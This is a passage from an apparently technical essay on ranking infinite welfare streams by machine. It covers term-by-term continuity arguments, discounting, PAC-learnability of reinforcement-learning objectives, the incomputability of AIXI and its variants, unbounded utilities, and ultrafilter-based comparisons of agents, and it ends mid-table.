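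Another limitation appears when the available options vary from one position to the next. *On cohesive powers of linear orders* (2020) describes a computable sequence of finite ordered lists that, when combined using any cohesive set C, gives an order with no greatest element. Suppose each list ranks the options available at one position from worst to best. Every list has a best option, but no program can pick it out at every position in C, even if finitely many exceptions are allowed. For any plan that a program can follow, another such plan is therefore better at all but finitely many positions in C.

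The choice of C is also arbitrary, like the choice of an ultrafilter. If almost all the members of C are odd, A ranks above B. Adding one to every member of C gives another cohesive set, whose members are almost all even, and A and B then tie. For some cohesive sets, a program can list every position outside the set. Harizanov and Srinivasan report that two such sets give cohesive powers of the fractions with the same structure if and only if a program can translate membership questions about each set into questions about the other. Shifting positions by one is such a translation, so the two number systems have the same structure even though they rank A and B differently.

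## Judging a world by reading it term by term

In all these comparisons, the machine has a finite text that fixes every term of each world. An agent that watches its world unfold gets only the terms, one after another, and has to answer after seeing finitely many. This rules out impartial rankings more thoroughly than undecidability does, because the agent lacks information about the unread terms that no amount of computing power can supply.

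### Finite reading makes values continuous

Suppose a machine can give the value of any stream to any requested precision. To give a value to within 0.01, it reads some number of terms, say 500, and prints a number. It would print the same number for every other stream with the same first 500 terms, so the true values of any two such streams differ by at most 0.02. The same reasoning works for every precision, so streams that agree for long enough have nearly equal values. This means that the function from streams to values is continuous.

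The long-run average isn't continuous in this sense. After a million 1s, the average of the whole stream could still be anything from 0 to 1. The lowest level of a stream isn't continuous either, because a 0 may come next.

The number of terms the machine reads can vary from stream to stream, but if there are only finitely many welfare levels, a single horizon H is enough for every stream at a given precision. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, adapt this result from computable analysis and give a procedure for finding H. It starts with H = 1 and runs the machine on every possible sequence of H terms. Whenever the machine tries to read a term beyond H, the procedure increases H by one and starts again. This search must end, because otherwise one could build, term by term, an infinite stream on which the machine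 read forever without printing a value.

### The rearrangement argument

Now suppose a machine reads two streams side by side and can declare one better than the other. If c is greater than d, weak Pareto requires it to declare c, c, c, … better than d, d, d, …, and it must do so after reading some finite number n of terms from each. Give it these two streams instead:

n c's, then d forever

n d's, then n c's, then d forever

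The first n terms are the same as before, so the machine again ranks the first stream as better. But swapping position i with position n + i, for each i from 1 to n, turns one stream into the other. Finite anonymity makes them equally good, so the machine is wrong. For example, if c = 2, d = 1 and n = 3, the streams are 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, … and 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 1, ….

No machine that reads streams term by term can compute a ranking that satisfies both weak Pareto and finite anonymity. The proof doesn't assume the ranking is complete or transitive, and the machine may run forever on pairs it can't rank. A halting oracle wouldn't help, because the argument depends only on how much of each stream the machine has read.

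Letting the machine toss coins doesn't help either. Suppose it only has to be right with probability at least ⅔. Then for some n, with probability above ½, it declares c, c, c, … better after reading at most n terms. It wrongly gives the same answer for the rearranged pair with probability above ½, which exceeds the ⅓ it is allowed.

Approximate values lead to the same contradiction. Suppose the values of c, c, c, … and d, d, d, … differ by 0.1. By continuity, if n is large enough, the value of the first rearranged stream is within 0.04 of the value of c, c, c, … and the value of the second is within 0.04 of the value of d, d, d, …. The values of the two rearranged streams then differ by at least 0.02, but finite anonymity requires them to be equal.

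A machine that may revise its answer can do better. If the welfare levels are 1, 2, 3, …, it can compare the lowest level it has read so far in each stream. Each of these minimums can fall only finitely many times, so the guesses eventually settle. The resulting ranking satisfies weak Pareto and finite anonymity. Revising doesn't help with almost weak Pareto. The programs F and G make every guessing machine fail because each new term they output depends on the machine's latest guess, and this works equally well when the machine reads only their output.

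### Diamond's theorem and notions of closeness

Economists found a related conflict by assuming continuity instead of deriving it. *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams* (Diamond, 1965) presents a theorem that no complete ranking with strong Pareto and finite anonymity is continuous. The paper considers two measures of how close two streams are, and this theorem uses the sup distance, which is the largest difference at any one position. Lauwers notes that Diamond credits the result to Yaari, and that Fleurbaey and Michel later proved it with weak Pareto.

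Whether continuity conflicts with impartiality depends on which streams count as close. The table compares four distances defined in *Ordering infinite utility streams* (Alcantud and Dubey, 2016). The middle columns give the distance from a stream of zeros to two streams whose total welfare is 1. The last column shows whether a continuous ranking can satisfy weak Pareto and finite anonymity when welfare ranges from 0 to 1.

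| Distance | Definition | A single 1 at position 1,000 | 0.001 at each of the first 1,000 positions | Impartial ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | sum of the differences, with the one at position n divided by 2ⁿ | 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰ | just under 0.001 | no |
| Campbell | 1/n, where n is the first position at which the streams differ | 0.001 | 1 | no |
| Sup | largest difference at any position | 1 | 0.001 | no |
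| Svensson | sum of all the differences, capped at 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |

Under the product distance, a unit of welfare becomes negligible if it comes late enough, and under the sup distance it becomes negligible if it is spread thinly enough. Alcantud and Dubey show that this causes the conflict with strong Pareto. For a class of distances that includes all of these except Campbell's, a suitable ranking exists exactly when streams with total welfare 1 can't come arbitrarily close to the zero stream.

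Lauwers objects that continuity is a technical condition open to manipulation, since every ranking is continuous under a suitable distance. This is a good objection to continuity as an ethical axiom, but for a machine that reads streams, the form of the input determines the distance. If the machine receives each welfare level exactly, two streams are close when they agree for a long time from the start, which is Campbell's notion. If it receives real numbers to limited precision, the product distance applies. Svensson's distance is unsuitable for such a machine because two streams can agree for a million terms and still be as far apart as possible.

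The rearrangement argument also shows that the machine fails when the only welfare levels are 0 and 1, a case Diamond's theorem doesn't cover. Any two different streams are then at sup distance 1, so every ranking is continuous and the theorem rules none of them out.

Alcantud and Dubey also weaken anonymity. They require only that moving a higher welfare level to an earlier position, in exchange for a lower one, never makes a stream better. Even this conflicts with weak Pareto and continuity in the sup or Campbell sense, whether or not the ranking is complete. For Campbell's distance, the proof uses the streams

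x = ½, ¾, ⅞, 15/16, …

y = ¾, ⅞, 15/16, 31/32, …

Weak Pareto ranks y above x. Suppose we move the ½ in x one place later at a time, swapping it with the higher level that follows. No swap makes the stream better, but after n swaps its first n terms match y's. A machine that ranked y above x after reading only n terms would also have to rank the swapped stream above x, although the only change is that one bad period comes later.

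A still weaker condition is compatible with strong Pareto and continuity. It allows a stream and its swapped version to be unranked, as long as moving the higher level earlier never makes the stream strictly better. Alcantud and Dubey's example multiplies the welfare at position i by i, and ranks x at least as high as y if x's weighted running total never falls behind y's. But a machine that reads the streams can't confirm that 1, 1, 1, … is better than 0, 0, 0, … under this rule, because the second stream could take the lead later. So continuity in the economists' sense doesn't guarantee that a machine can use an incomplete ranking.

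### Why discounting passes

A machine can apply discounting to streams on a tape because it can calculate in advance the most that the unread terms could add. If welfare lies between 0 and 1, everything after position n is worth at most δⁿ, on the same scale as before. At the 1.4 percent rate, a machine that has read fifty 1s in one stream and fifty 0s in the other can stop, because the first is worth at least 0.501 and the second at most 0.499.

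The machine gives the same answer even if the first stream continues with 0s forever and the second continues with fifty 1s and then 0s forever, which would make the two streams finite rearrangements of each other. A higher δ makes the machine read further before it stops, but for every δ below 1, some finite n is enough.

Any machine that satisfies weak Pareto will show the same bias at some point, whether or not it discounts explicitly. It ranks n good periods now above n good periods later, all else equal. Economists call this impatience. *Myopic topologies* (1986) credits Diamond with proving that product continuity imposes an eventual form of it on preferences that favour more welfare. If the positions are people instead of times, the machine favours whoever comes early in the list.

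Discounting also needs a limit on welfare that is known in advance. At the 1.4 percent rate, welfare of 1.1 million after a thousand periods of zero is worth about as much as welfare of 1 at the start. *Future-blindness and the product topology* (Andrade, Bastianello and Orrillo, 2026) studies streams that are each bounded but have no common bound. It calls a preference eventually blind if, whenever x is better than y, there is a date after which no improvement to y, however large, can reverse the ranking. The product topology is the finest locally convex topology (roughly, the strictest standard of closeness in a broad family) that makes every continuous preference eventually blind. The only weighted sums that are continuous under it give zero weight to all but finitely many positions. Without a known limit on welfare, a machine that values streams by a weighted sum must therefore ignore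 everything after some fixed date.

### Learning a goal from samples

Horizons also affect what an agent can learn. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error in an environment with finitely many states and actions. Each action leads to the next state with probabilities the agent doesn't know. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an objective scores every infinite path through the environment, much as a social welfare function scores every stream.

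An objective is PAC-learnable (for "probably approximately correct") if an algorithm can find an ε-optimal policy with probability at least 1 − η, for any margin ε and failure probability η. An ε-optimal policy is one whose expected score is within ε of the best achievable. The number of samples must also have an upper limit that depends only on ε, η and the numbers of states and actions, not on the transition probabilities.

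Yang and colleagues prove that every uniformly continuous objective is PAC-learnable. "Uniformly" means that, for a given precision, one horizon H works for all paths. The proof replaces the objective with one that looks only at the first H steps and fills in the rest with a fixed repeated step, which changes every score only slightly. It then treats each possible history of up to H steps as a separate state and applies an existing algorithm for fixed-length tasks. If the objective is computable, a program can find H by the search described above and then carry out the rest of the method.

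The theorem guarantees that a finite number of samples is enough, but that number may be too large to be practical. With 10 states, 2 actions and a horizon of 332 steps, there are about 10⁴³² possible histories. Ordinary discounted rewards avoid this problem because each reward depends only on the current state and action.

Continuity is sufficient for learnability but not necessary. For example, suppose an objective gives 0 to the path abaabaaab…, in which the runs of a's keep getting longer, and 1 to every other path. The objective is discontinuous at that path. But a policy with no memory produces the path with probability zero in any finite environment, so it gets the top score without learning anything. Yang and colleagues know of no similar objective in the literature.

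Many discontinuous objectives are not learnable. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) studies goals written in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually". It proves that such a goal is PAC-learnable, with a number of samples that grows at most polynomially, if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a path satisfies the goal. For example, "the pole stays up for 100 steps" is learnable, but "the pole always stays up" is not.

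The simplest example from Yang and colleagues has a starting state and two permanent states, one good and one bad. One action leads to the good state with probability p and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. The other action leads to the bad state with the same probability. The agent's goal is to reach the good state eventually, but it doesn't know which action is which and can only guess until it has seen one of them take effect. To keep the probability of failure below η, it needs at least log(2η)/log(1 − p) samples. For η = 0.1, that is about 1,600 samples if p is 0.001 and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no number of samples is enough for every environment. They also ran several published algorithms on this example and found that the number of samples needed rose steeply as p fell.

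The example also shows how impartiality makes learning harder. Suppose welfare is 1 in the good state and 0 elsewhere. The long-run average is then 1 for the right action and 0 for the wrong one, however small p is. If an agent instead discounts at 1.4 percent and p is one in a million, the right action is worth only about 0.00007, because the good state will probably come very late, so the agent can guess wrong and still be ε-optimal for any reasonable ε.

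Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, confirm that average reward has the same problem, and show that one extra number, the recurrence time, solves it for temporal-logic goals. The recurrence time is how long a run needs to visit every state in some inescapable group twice with probability at least 1 − ε. Their algorithm treats any action it hasn't tried often enough as leading to success, so it keeps exploring until it has good estimates for every action that matters. The number of samples it needs is polynomial in the recurrence time and the other parameters. Kearns and Singh had earlier used a similar quantity for average reward, the time a policy needs to get close to its long-run average.

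*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) translates temporal-logic goals into average-reward goals with the same optimal policies. An agent can then use average-reward methods, but the 2021 theorem still rules out a finite-sample guarantee that holds in every environment, whatever method the agent uses.

### An agent with a theory

One might object that no sensible agent judges its world only by the data so far. Astronomers, for instance, predict eclipses before they happen. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* makes a related point against what it calls reductive utility, the view that an agent must be able to compute a world's utility from a full description of it. Suppose the utility is 1 if someone ever presses a certain button and 0 if nobody does. No machine can compute this by reading the history, because a press could always come later. But an agent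 that can prove its plan includes pressing the button tomorrow can give the plan a value of 1 today.

The objection is correct, and a theory can help a great deal. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) notes that an agent that knows all the transition probabilities of a finite environment can compute, in polynomial time, the best long-run average and a policy that achieves it. In the example with the good and bad states, an agent that knows which action is which has nothing left to learn. A theory in the form of an arbitrary program is less useful, because comparing worlds described by such programs is undecidable in general.

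The agent also has to get its theory from somewhere, and for undiscounted goals a nearly correct theory may not be good enough. Perez and colleagues describe an environment in which the aim is to stay in the initial state forever. One action always stays, and the other leaves permanently with probability p. The second action's long-run average is 1 if p is zero, but 0 if p is one in a million. An agent that has tried it a thousand times without leaving can't confidently tell these theories apart. Under discounting at 1.4 percent, confusing them lowers the value achieved by only about 0.00007.

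A prior probability lets the agent act, but it doesn't restore the guarantee. In the earlier example, an agent that initially considers the two actions equally likely to be the good one and has seen neither take effect still has only a 50 percent chance of reaching the good state.

An assumption that limits how long the environment's behaviour can stay hidden does restore it. Examples are a known recurrence time and a known lower limit on all non-zero transition probabilities. The second can give a very weak guarantee in practice. With ten states, a lower limit of 0.1 and ε = 0.1, Perez and colleagues' formula guarantees only that the recurrence time is below about 600 billion steps.

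The same kind of assumption lets an agent evaluate some streams from finitely many terms. If the agent knows that a stream repeats a block of at most seven numbers from the start, the first 14 terms determine the whole stream, so it can compute the long-run average exactly. The rearrangement argument doesn't apply, because a stream of n c's followed by d forever doesn't repeat such a block once n is 7 or more.

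## Universal agents and undiscounted goals

Assumptions such as a known recurrence time are useful only to a designer who can justify them. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, requires only the much weaker assumption that, roughly, some possibly randomized program generates the environment's responses. Because AIXI is an ideal rather than a practical design, it is a good test of what an agent with unlimited computing time could do about an infinite future.

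### How AIXI works

In each cycle the agent takes an action and then receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. There are finitely many possible actions and percepts.

AIXI starts from a version of Solomonoff's prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 for predicting sequences. Imagine a machine that can run any program, and use fair coin tosses to write the program it runs. The prior probability M(x) of a sequence x is the probability that the machine's output starts with x:

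M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output starts with x

A 10-bit program contributes 1/1,024 and a 15-bit program 1/32,768, so sequences with short programs get most of the probability. AIXI uses the same idea for environments that respond to actions. Every such environment gets a positive weight, and the agent's beliefs are the weighted average of their predictions.

As percepts arrive, AIXI updates the weights by Bayes' rule. The 10-bit and 15-bit programs, for example, start with odds of 32 to 1 in favor of the shorter one. If the longer program predicts the next six percepts with certainty and the shorter one gives each of them a probability of ½, the odds become 32 to 64, so the longer program then has twice the weight of the shorter one.

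AIXI chooses an action by considering every percept that could follow, the best action after each of those, every percept that could follow that action, and so on. It averages over percepts and maximises over actions. A discount function multiplies the reward at step t by a weight γₜ, and the weights must have a finite sum. Geometric weights δᵗ meet this condition, and so does a fixed lifetime, in which the first m steps have weight 1 and later steps have weight 0.

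*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as optimal in the sense that it maximises expected total reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the prior. This doesn't guarantee success in any particular environment. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), researchers once conjectured that AIXI would eventually act optimally in every computable environment, but a bad choice of universal prior can prevent this.

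### Where incomputability enters

Ideally the prior would include only programs that never stop producing output, but no program can list exactly those programs. Solomonoff's prior therefore also includes programs that eventually stop, so the probabilities of the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. A probability assignment with this defect is called a semimeasure.

A machine can approximate M(x) from below by running all programs for longer and longer and adding a program's contribution once its output starts with x. The total never falls, but the machine can't determine how much more will be added. The probability of the next percept is a ratio of two such totals, so its estimates can rise or fall. This probability is limit computable but not computable. Leike and Hutter report that removing the programs that stop produces a prior that isn't even limit computable.

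They also prove that AIXI is not computable for any choice of universal machine. Their proof uses an environment that gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and 1 at every step after the agent first deviates. If AIXI were computable, this environment would be too, so it would have some positive prior weight w. AIXI would learn to predict the zeros, and its expected value would fall below w. But deviating would have an expected value of at least w, because this environment alone contributes that much. AIXI's policy would therefore not be optimal, which contradicts its definition.

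Ties between actions cause further difficulty. If two actions have exactly the same value, either is a good choice, but as a machine refines its estimates, the action with the higher estimate may keep changing, so the machine never settles on one. An ε-optimal agent avoids this problem by estimating each value closely enough and taking the action with the highest estimate.

The remaining obstacle comes from Hutter's original, iterative definition of value. It adds up the rewards until step m, counting only histories in which the environment is still running at step m, and then takes the limit as m grows. Rewards therefore count only in futures that last forever. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another gives 0.01 and the environment continues forever with no further reward. The iterative definition gives the first action a value of zero, so the agent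 chooses the second.

Leike and Hutter's recursive definition instead weights each reward by the probability that the agent receives it, and so favours the action that gives a reward of 1. It is also easier to compute, because rewards are never negative, so including more steps can only raise the total, and a machine no longer has to determine which futures last forever.

The table summarises the results for agents with an infinite discounted horizon. The negative results for the iterative version hold for some universal machines.

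| Agent | Exactly optimal policy | ε-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment, which never ends | limit computable | computable |
| AIXI, recursive value | not computable; a double halting oracle is enough | limit computable |
| AIXI, iterative value | not limit computable | not limit computable |

For the recursive version, Leike and Hutter get the limit-computable ideal they wanted by accepting a small margin of error, which can shrink to zero over time at any computable rate.

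### What discounting contributes

The result in the first row of the table depends on bounded rewards and weights with a finite sum. Together, these let the agent plan up to some step and ignore all later steps. An undiscounted goal has no such cutoff, and allowing a margin of error doesn't solve this problem.

Suppose an agent knows its environment completely and has to maximise its long-run average reward. The environment displays a number n, chosen at random so that every number has some chance of appearing. The agent then makes a single, permanent choice between "left" and "right". The environment runs the nth program in a list of all guessing programs, with n as its input. Whenever the program's latest guess is "left", choosing left earns a reward of 0 and choosing right earns 1. Otherwise the rewards are swapped. As with the programs F and G, each reward is easy to calculate.

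If the agent's policy is limit computable, some program on the list produces guesses that settle on the policy's choice for every number displayed. When the environment displays that program's own number, the option the agent chooses gives a reward of 0 forever once the guesses have settled, while the other option gives 1 forever. The agent's long-run average reward is then 1 below the best possible, which is the largest possible gap. So no limit-computable policy is ε-optimal after every history for any ε below 1, although a computable policy would be if the agent discounted its rewards. The agent also fails under the overtaking criterion, because the option it rejects overtakes the one it chooses.

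The agent in this example has nothing to learn, so a better prior wouldn't help it. Leike and Hutter prove several hardness results by constructing a universal prior that gives one difficult environment a large weight. The same method extends this example to some universal agents. Leike and Hutter's positive results therefore don't support impartial criteria.

### Newer universal agents

Several recent variants of AIXI change how the agent learns, or let it reason about agents like itself. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) presents AIQI, which learns from its past actions and the rewards that followed to predict how much reward each action will bring, without modelling the environment. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted reward, but occasionally acts at random. Kim and Lee prove that, under suitable assumptions, AIQI's value eventually stays within ε of the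 best achievable with probability 1. AIXI lacks this guarantee for small ε, because no deterministic policy can have it. Kim and Lee also ran experiments with a computable approximation of AIQI.

AIQI depends on discounting even more visibly than AIXI does, because it can't record the result of an action until later rewards hardly matter. At the 1.4 percent discount rate and a tolerance of one hundredth, that again takes 332 steps. An agent whose goal was the long-run average reward would never have a result to record, because the average after an action isn't known at any step.

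Other work studies an agent whose environment contains agents as powerful as itself. AIXI isn't computable, so its hypotheses may not include an environment that contains another AIXI. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, explains that the problem recurs with an ordinary oracle, because machines with the oracle can't compute an optimal predictor for everything they can approximate from below.

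A reflective oracle answers questions about the output of randomised programs that may consult the same oracle. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program will output 1 with probability above ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Always answering yes would be wrong, and so would always answering no. A reflective oracle can avoid the contradiction by answering yes half the time, because the probability is then exactly ½ and the rules allow a random answer in that case. Some reflective oracles are limit computable, and a predictor that uses one can belong to its own hypothesis class. Kim and Lee use a reflective oracle to ensure that AIQI's hypotheses include a correct one about its own future rewards. Handling self-reference in this way doesn't make an infinite future any easier to value.

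### Utility functions other than total reward

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) replaces the discounted sum with any continuous utility function on histories. Any utility that a machine can compute by reading a history is continuous, and continuity guarantees that an optimal policy exists.

A designer who assigns utilities to whole histories must decide how to interpret the missing probability in the prior. The designer can treat it as the chance that the history ends, which Wyeth and Hutter call the death interpretation, but must then assign utilities to finite histories as well as infinite ones. The designer can also treat it as ignorance about what happens next. The prior then represents a set of probability distributions, one for each way of dividing the missing probability among possible continuations.

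Wyeth and Hutter evaluate a policy under ignorance using the Choquet integral, a generalised average from the theory of imprecise probability. Here it equals the lowest expected utility under any distribution in the set, so it assigns the missing probability after each history to the worst possible continuation.

In one of their examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 1. A risky action gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, the environment has a ½ probability of ending before giving the reward. The reward at step t has weight 1/2ᵗ. Always taking the safe action is worth ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1. If missing probability means death, always taking the risky action is worth 2 × (¼ + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = ⅔, so the safe action is better.

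If it means ignorance, and the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every later step. This adds another 2/3, for a total of 4/3, and makes the risky action better. The two readings agree if 0 is also a possible reward, because the worst continuation then gives no reward. For non-negative rewards that include 0, the Choquet integral always equals the recursive value.

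Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability corresponds to a chance of death. It may only reflect hypotheses that have stopped making predictions. But they concede that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst. The example suggests that the choice deserves more attention than it usually gets, because the rewards the designer listed as possible can affect whether a danger deters the agent.

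The ignorance reading does have a computational advantage. If a program can approximate the continuous utility function and the agent's probabilities from below, it can also approximate the Choquet value from below. The program counts missing probability at the worst possible utility, so its estimate can only rise as it runs longer and assigns some of that probability to actual continuations.

Under the death reading, approximation of values from below can fail when rewards may be negative. A history that seemed to have ended may turn out to continue with losses, which lowers the estimate. Approximation from below is only a modest advantage, because an ε-optimal policy needs only limit-computable values, and updating on new percepts often rules it out anyway.

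### A goal with no best plan

Overtaking and the long-run average are not continuous, so Wyeth and Hutter's existence result doesn't cover them. Wyeth and Hutter give an example of an undiscounted goal with no optimal policy. At every step the agent can act or wait. The first time it acts, at step t, it receives a reward of 1 − 1/t, and it never receives any other reward. Acting at step 2 yields 0.5 and acting at step 100 yields 0.99. Acting one step later always yields more, but waiting forever yields 0.

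The utility function is discontinuous at the history in which the agent waits forever. As the agent delays acting, its history matches that one for longer and its utility approaches 1, but waiting forever has utility 0. Randomising doesn't help, because an average of numbers below 1 is also below 1.

An agent that always compares acting now with acting at the next step will wait forever and get the worst possible result. Accepting any plan within a fixed margin ε of the best achievable value prevents this. With ε = 0.01, for example, a plan to act at step 101 is good enough. In Leike and Hutter's discounted setting, the margin can shrink at any computable rate, but without discounting some rates are too fast. No policy stays within 1/(t + 1) of the best achievable value at every step t, because acting at step t loses 1/t. Discounting at 1.4 percent removes the difficulty and makes step 9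 the best time to act.

### Utilities with no upper limit

If utility is unbounded, the expected value of even a single policy may not exist. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considers an agent that sends a number to an unknown environment and receives one back. The agent assigns a positive probability to every computable environment consistent with its data, and these probabilities don't shrink faster than some computable function. De Blanc proves that, under these assumptions, the expected utilities of a computable utility function converge if and only if the function is bounded.

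The proof uses the fact that short programs can produce extremely large numbers. Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs produces. B exceeds every computable function infinitely often. For each n, de Blanc constructs an environment that fits the data and produces an outcome whose utility is at least B(n) in absolute value. This environment has probability at least 1/q(n), where q is a computable function. Since B(n) exceeds q(n) infinitely often, infinitely many environments contribute at least 1 in absolute value to the expected utility, and the sum doesn't converge.

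*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the argument to agents that interact with their environment forever and assign utilities to infinite sequences of percepts. If a computable utility function has no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is either undefined or +∞. If it has no lower limit either, the expected utility is undefined. This remains true after any finite amount of experience, because infinitely many of the environments that cause the problem are still consistent with what the agent has observed.

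Infinitarian paralysis can therefore arise even if every possible world has a finite value. Discounting doesn't prevent it when welfare is unlimited, since a single large enough welfare value can offset the discount. Hyperreal expected values wouldn't diverge, but they would depend on the order in which the programs are listed, as they did in the St Petersburg gamble.

De Blanc mentions several ways to avoid the problem. The agent could consider fewer environments, have utilities that depend on something other than its percepts, or use an uncomputable utility function, such as the length of the shortest program for a sequence, which is unbounded but has a finite expected value. The simplest solution is a bounded utility function. The long-run average of rewards between 0 and 1 is bounded, so its expected value exists (using the lower limit if the average doesn't converge). But this average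 is discontinuous, and de Blanc's result doesn't help anyone compute it.

### Combining a universal prior with overtaking

A designer could keep the universal prior but replace the discounted sum with overtaking. The designer can then compare policies by applying overtaking to their streams of expected rewards, as in Bostrom's example with two acts. Whether one known stream of fractions overtakes another is a Σ₂ question. The question is harder under a universal prior because the expected rewards are in general only limit computable, even for a computable policy.

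The increase depends on the version of overtaking. Under Zame's version, one policy is better if, for some positive margin and some step T, its lead is at least the margin at every later step. By Leike and Hutter's rules for comparing numbers, whether a limit-computable lead reaches a given margin is a Π₂ question. Asking whether a suitable margin and step exist makes the whole comparison Σ₃, one level higher than before. Without the margin, the lead only has to be positive at every step after T. Whether one limit-computable number is strictly greater than another is a Σ₂ question, so asking whether there is a T after which this holds at every step is Σ₄. These are upper bounds, and particular comparisons may be easier.

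Alternatively, the agent could choose the policy that is more likely to produce the better stream. *Effective recurrence for computable measure-preserving transformations* (2026) includes the general result that, if the prior is computable, a machine with a halting oracle can approximate the probability of a Σ₂ event from below. Whether one stream overtakes another with probability above 90 percent is then also a Σ₂ question, so uncertainty doesn't make the question harder. Solomonoff's prior becomes a proper probability distribution after rescaling, but it is then only limit computable. Applying the same result relative to a halting oracle places the question in Σ₃.

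Choosing by probability also ignores how much better one stream is than another, and it can produce cycles. Suppose three states are equally likely, and policies X, Y and Z rank in the order X, Y, Z in one state, Y, Z, X in another and Z, X, Y in the last. Then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each with probability ⅔.

For ordinary discounted values, the prior is usually the main source of incomputability. *The arithmetic hierarchy of real functions*, an introduction to the subject by Wyeth and Hutter, points out that the sums and products in a value function usually lie lower in the hierarchy than the prior does. Overtaking, by contrast, adds its own quantifiers to those in the prior. Wyeth and Hutter leave utility functions higher in the arithmetical hierarchy to future work.

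### Comparing agents with an ultrafilter

Free ultrafilters also have a direct use in AI theory. The usual measure of an agent's performance across environments, the Legg–Hutter score, is the agent's expected total reward averaged over all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) proposes comparing agents by an election instead. Each environment in an infinite list counts as a vote for whichever agent earns more reward in it, or for a tie. A free ultrafilter determines which sets of environments count as winning majorities.

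Ranking agents by their reward in a single environment would work poorly. For any agent and any deterministic environment, another agent earns the same reward by ignoring everything it observes and repeating the actions the first agent would take there. As with infinite electorates, only a free ultrafilter avoids a dictator, which here is a single environment that determines the ranking. Alexander therefore concentrates on free ultrafilters, which give a complete and transitive ranking of all agents.

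Nobody can run this comparison, because nobody can specify the ultrafilter. The Legg–Hutter score has an explicit definition once a universal machine is fixed, though it isn't computable either. Alexander's method is useful for proving theorems that hold for every choice of ultrafilter. Alexander and Pedersen use it in *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) to study whether agents keep their relative ranking when researchers convert them from one formal model of reinforcement learning to another. They chose it because they couldn't prove such results for the Legg–Hutter score.

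In one of Alexander's theorems, one agent does better in environments whose first observation is an even number, and another does better in those whose first observation is odd. A combined agent looks at the first observation and then copies whichever agent does better in that kind of environment. It does at least as well as both in every environment and better than each in infinitely many, yet every ultrafilter ranks it as exactly equal to one of them. If the environments with an even first observation form a majority under the ultrafilter, the combined agent ties with the first agent, because its gains in the other environments don't affect the ranking.

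## Worlds that can be compared exactly

The negative results so far concern machines that must handle every program or every computable environment. A designer can often avoid these results if they know the machine will only have to handle worlds of a certain kind. For some kinds of world, a short program gives a complete and impartial ranking.

### Worlds that differ only up to a known date

The easiest case is a choice whose effects end by a known date n. Worlds x and y then have the same welfare at every later position, and a program only has to add up the differences until then:

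D = (x₁ − y₁) + (x₂ − y₂) + … + (xₙ − yₙ)

Suppose worlds x and y are identical after position n, and let D be the sum of the differences, x minus y, over the first n positions. If D is positive, x is better, and if it is negative, y is better. For example, if x starts 3, 0, 5, y starts 2, 4, 1, and both continue in the same way, the differences are 1, −4 and 4, so x is better by 1. From position n onwards, x's running total minus y's is exactly D, so overtaking, hyperreal values and the patient limit with a margin all give the same ranking. Only the long-run average gives a different result, because it ranks any two such worlds as equally good.

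The program doesn't need to compute what happens after n, as long as it is the same in both worlds. The shared future could even be uncomputable. A machine that reads the streams from a tape can also make the comparison, since the worlds don't differ after position n. If n is later than necessary, the comparison takes longer but gives the same result.

Without a known date, the problem becomes undecidable again, even if the worlds differ at only one position, as in the earlier example of a world with a single 1 at the step when a program P stops. It remains undecidable even if the same program generates every world. *An undecidable problem in dynamics* (2026) points out that a single universal program can run any other program on any input, so the halting problem is undecidable even for one fixed machine whose input varies.

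The same difficulty arises with a single fixed polynomial in ten variables. If we treat one variable as a parameter a, no program can determine for every a whether whole numbers for the other nine can make the polynomial zero. We could number all the lists of nine whole numbers and let world a have welfare 1 at position n if the nth list is the first solution, and 0 otherwise. Finding the welfare at any position then takes only arithmetic, but no program can determine for every a whether world a is better than the zero world.

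The comparison is still limit computable, because a machine can guess from the sign of the sum so far, and that sign stops changing after the last difference.

### Repeating streams

Some streams have an initial part and then repeat one block forever. A program can receive the initial part and the block as two finite lists of fractions, and it needs only two numbers from each stream to compare them. Let g be the average of the block. The sum of the first n terms, Sₙ, grows roughly like n × g, and the remainder Sₙ − n × g eventually repeats. Let h be the average of this remainder over one cycle. The program ranks the stream with the higher g above the other, and if the two have the same g, it ranks them by h in the same way.

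For A = 1, 0, 1, 0, …, the running totals are 1, 1, 2, 2, … and g is ½. Subtracting n/2 from the nth total leaves ½, 0, ½, 0, …, which averages ¼, so h is ¼. For B = 0, 1, 0, 1, …, g is also ½, but the remainders are −½, 0, −½, 0, …, so h is −¼. A therefore ranks above B by ½.

If g differs between two streams, the lead (the running total of one minus that of the other) grows without limit, and all the criteria in the table below give the same ranking. If g is the same, the lead eventually repeats, and the criteria differ in how they rank the streams. In the first example, the lead of A over B is 1, 0, 1, 0, …. The second example compares Bostrom's repeating block 1, −2, 1 with zeros, and the lead is 1, −1, 0, 1, −1, 0, ….

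| Criterion | Test when g is the same | A and B | 1, −2, 1, … and zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
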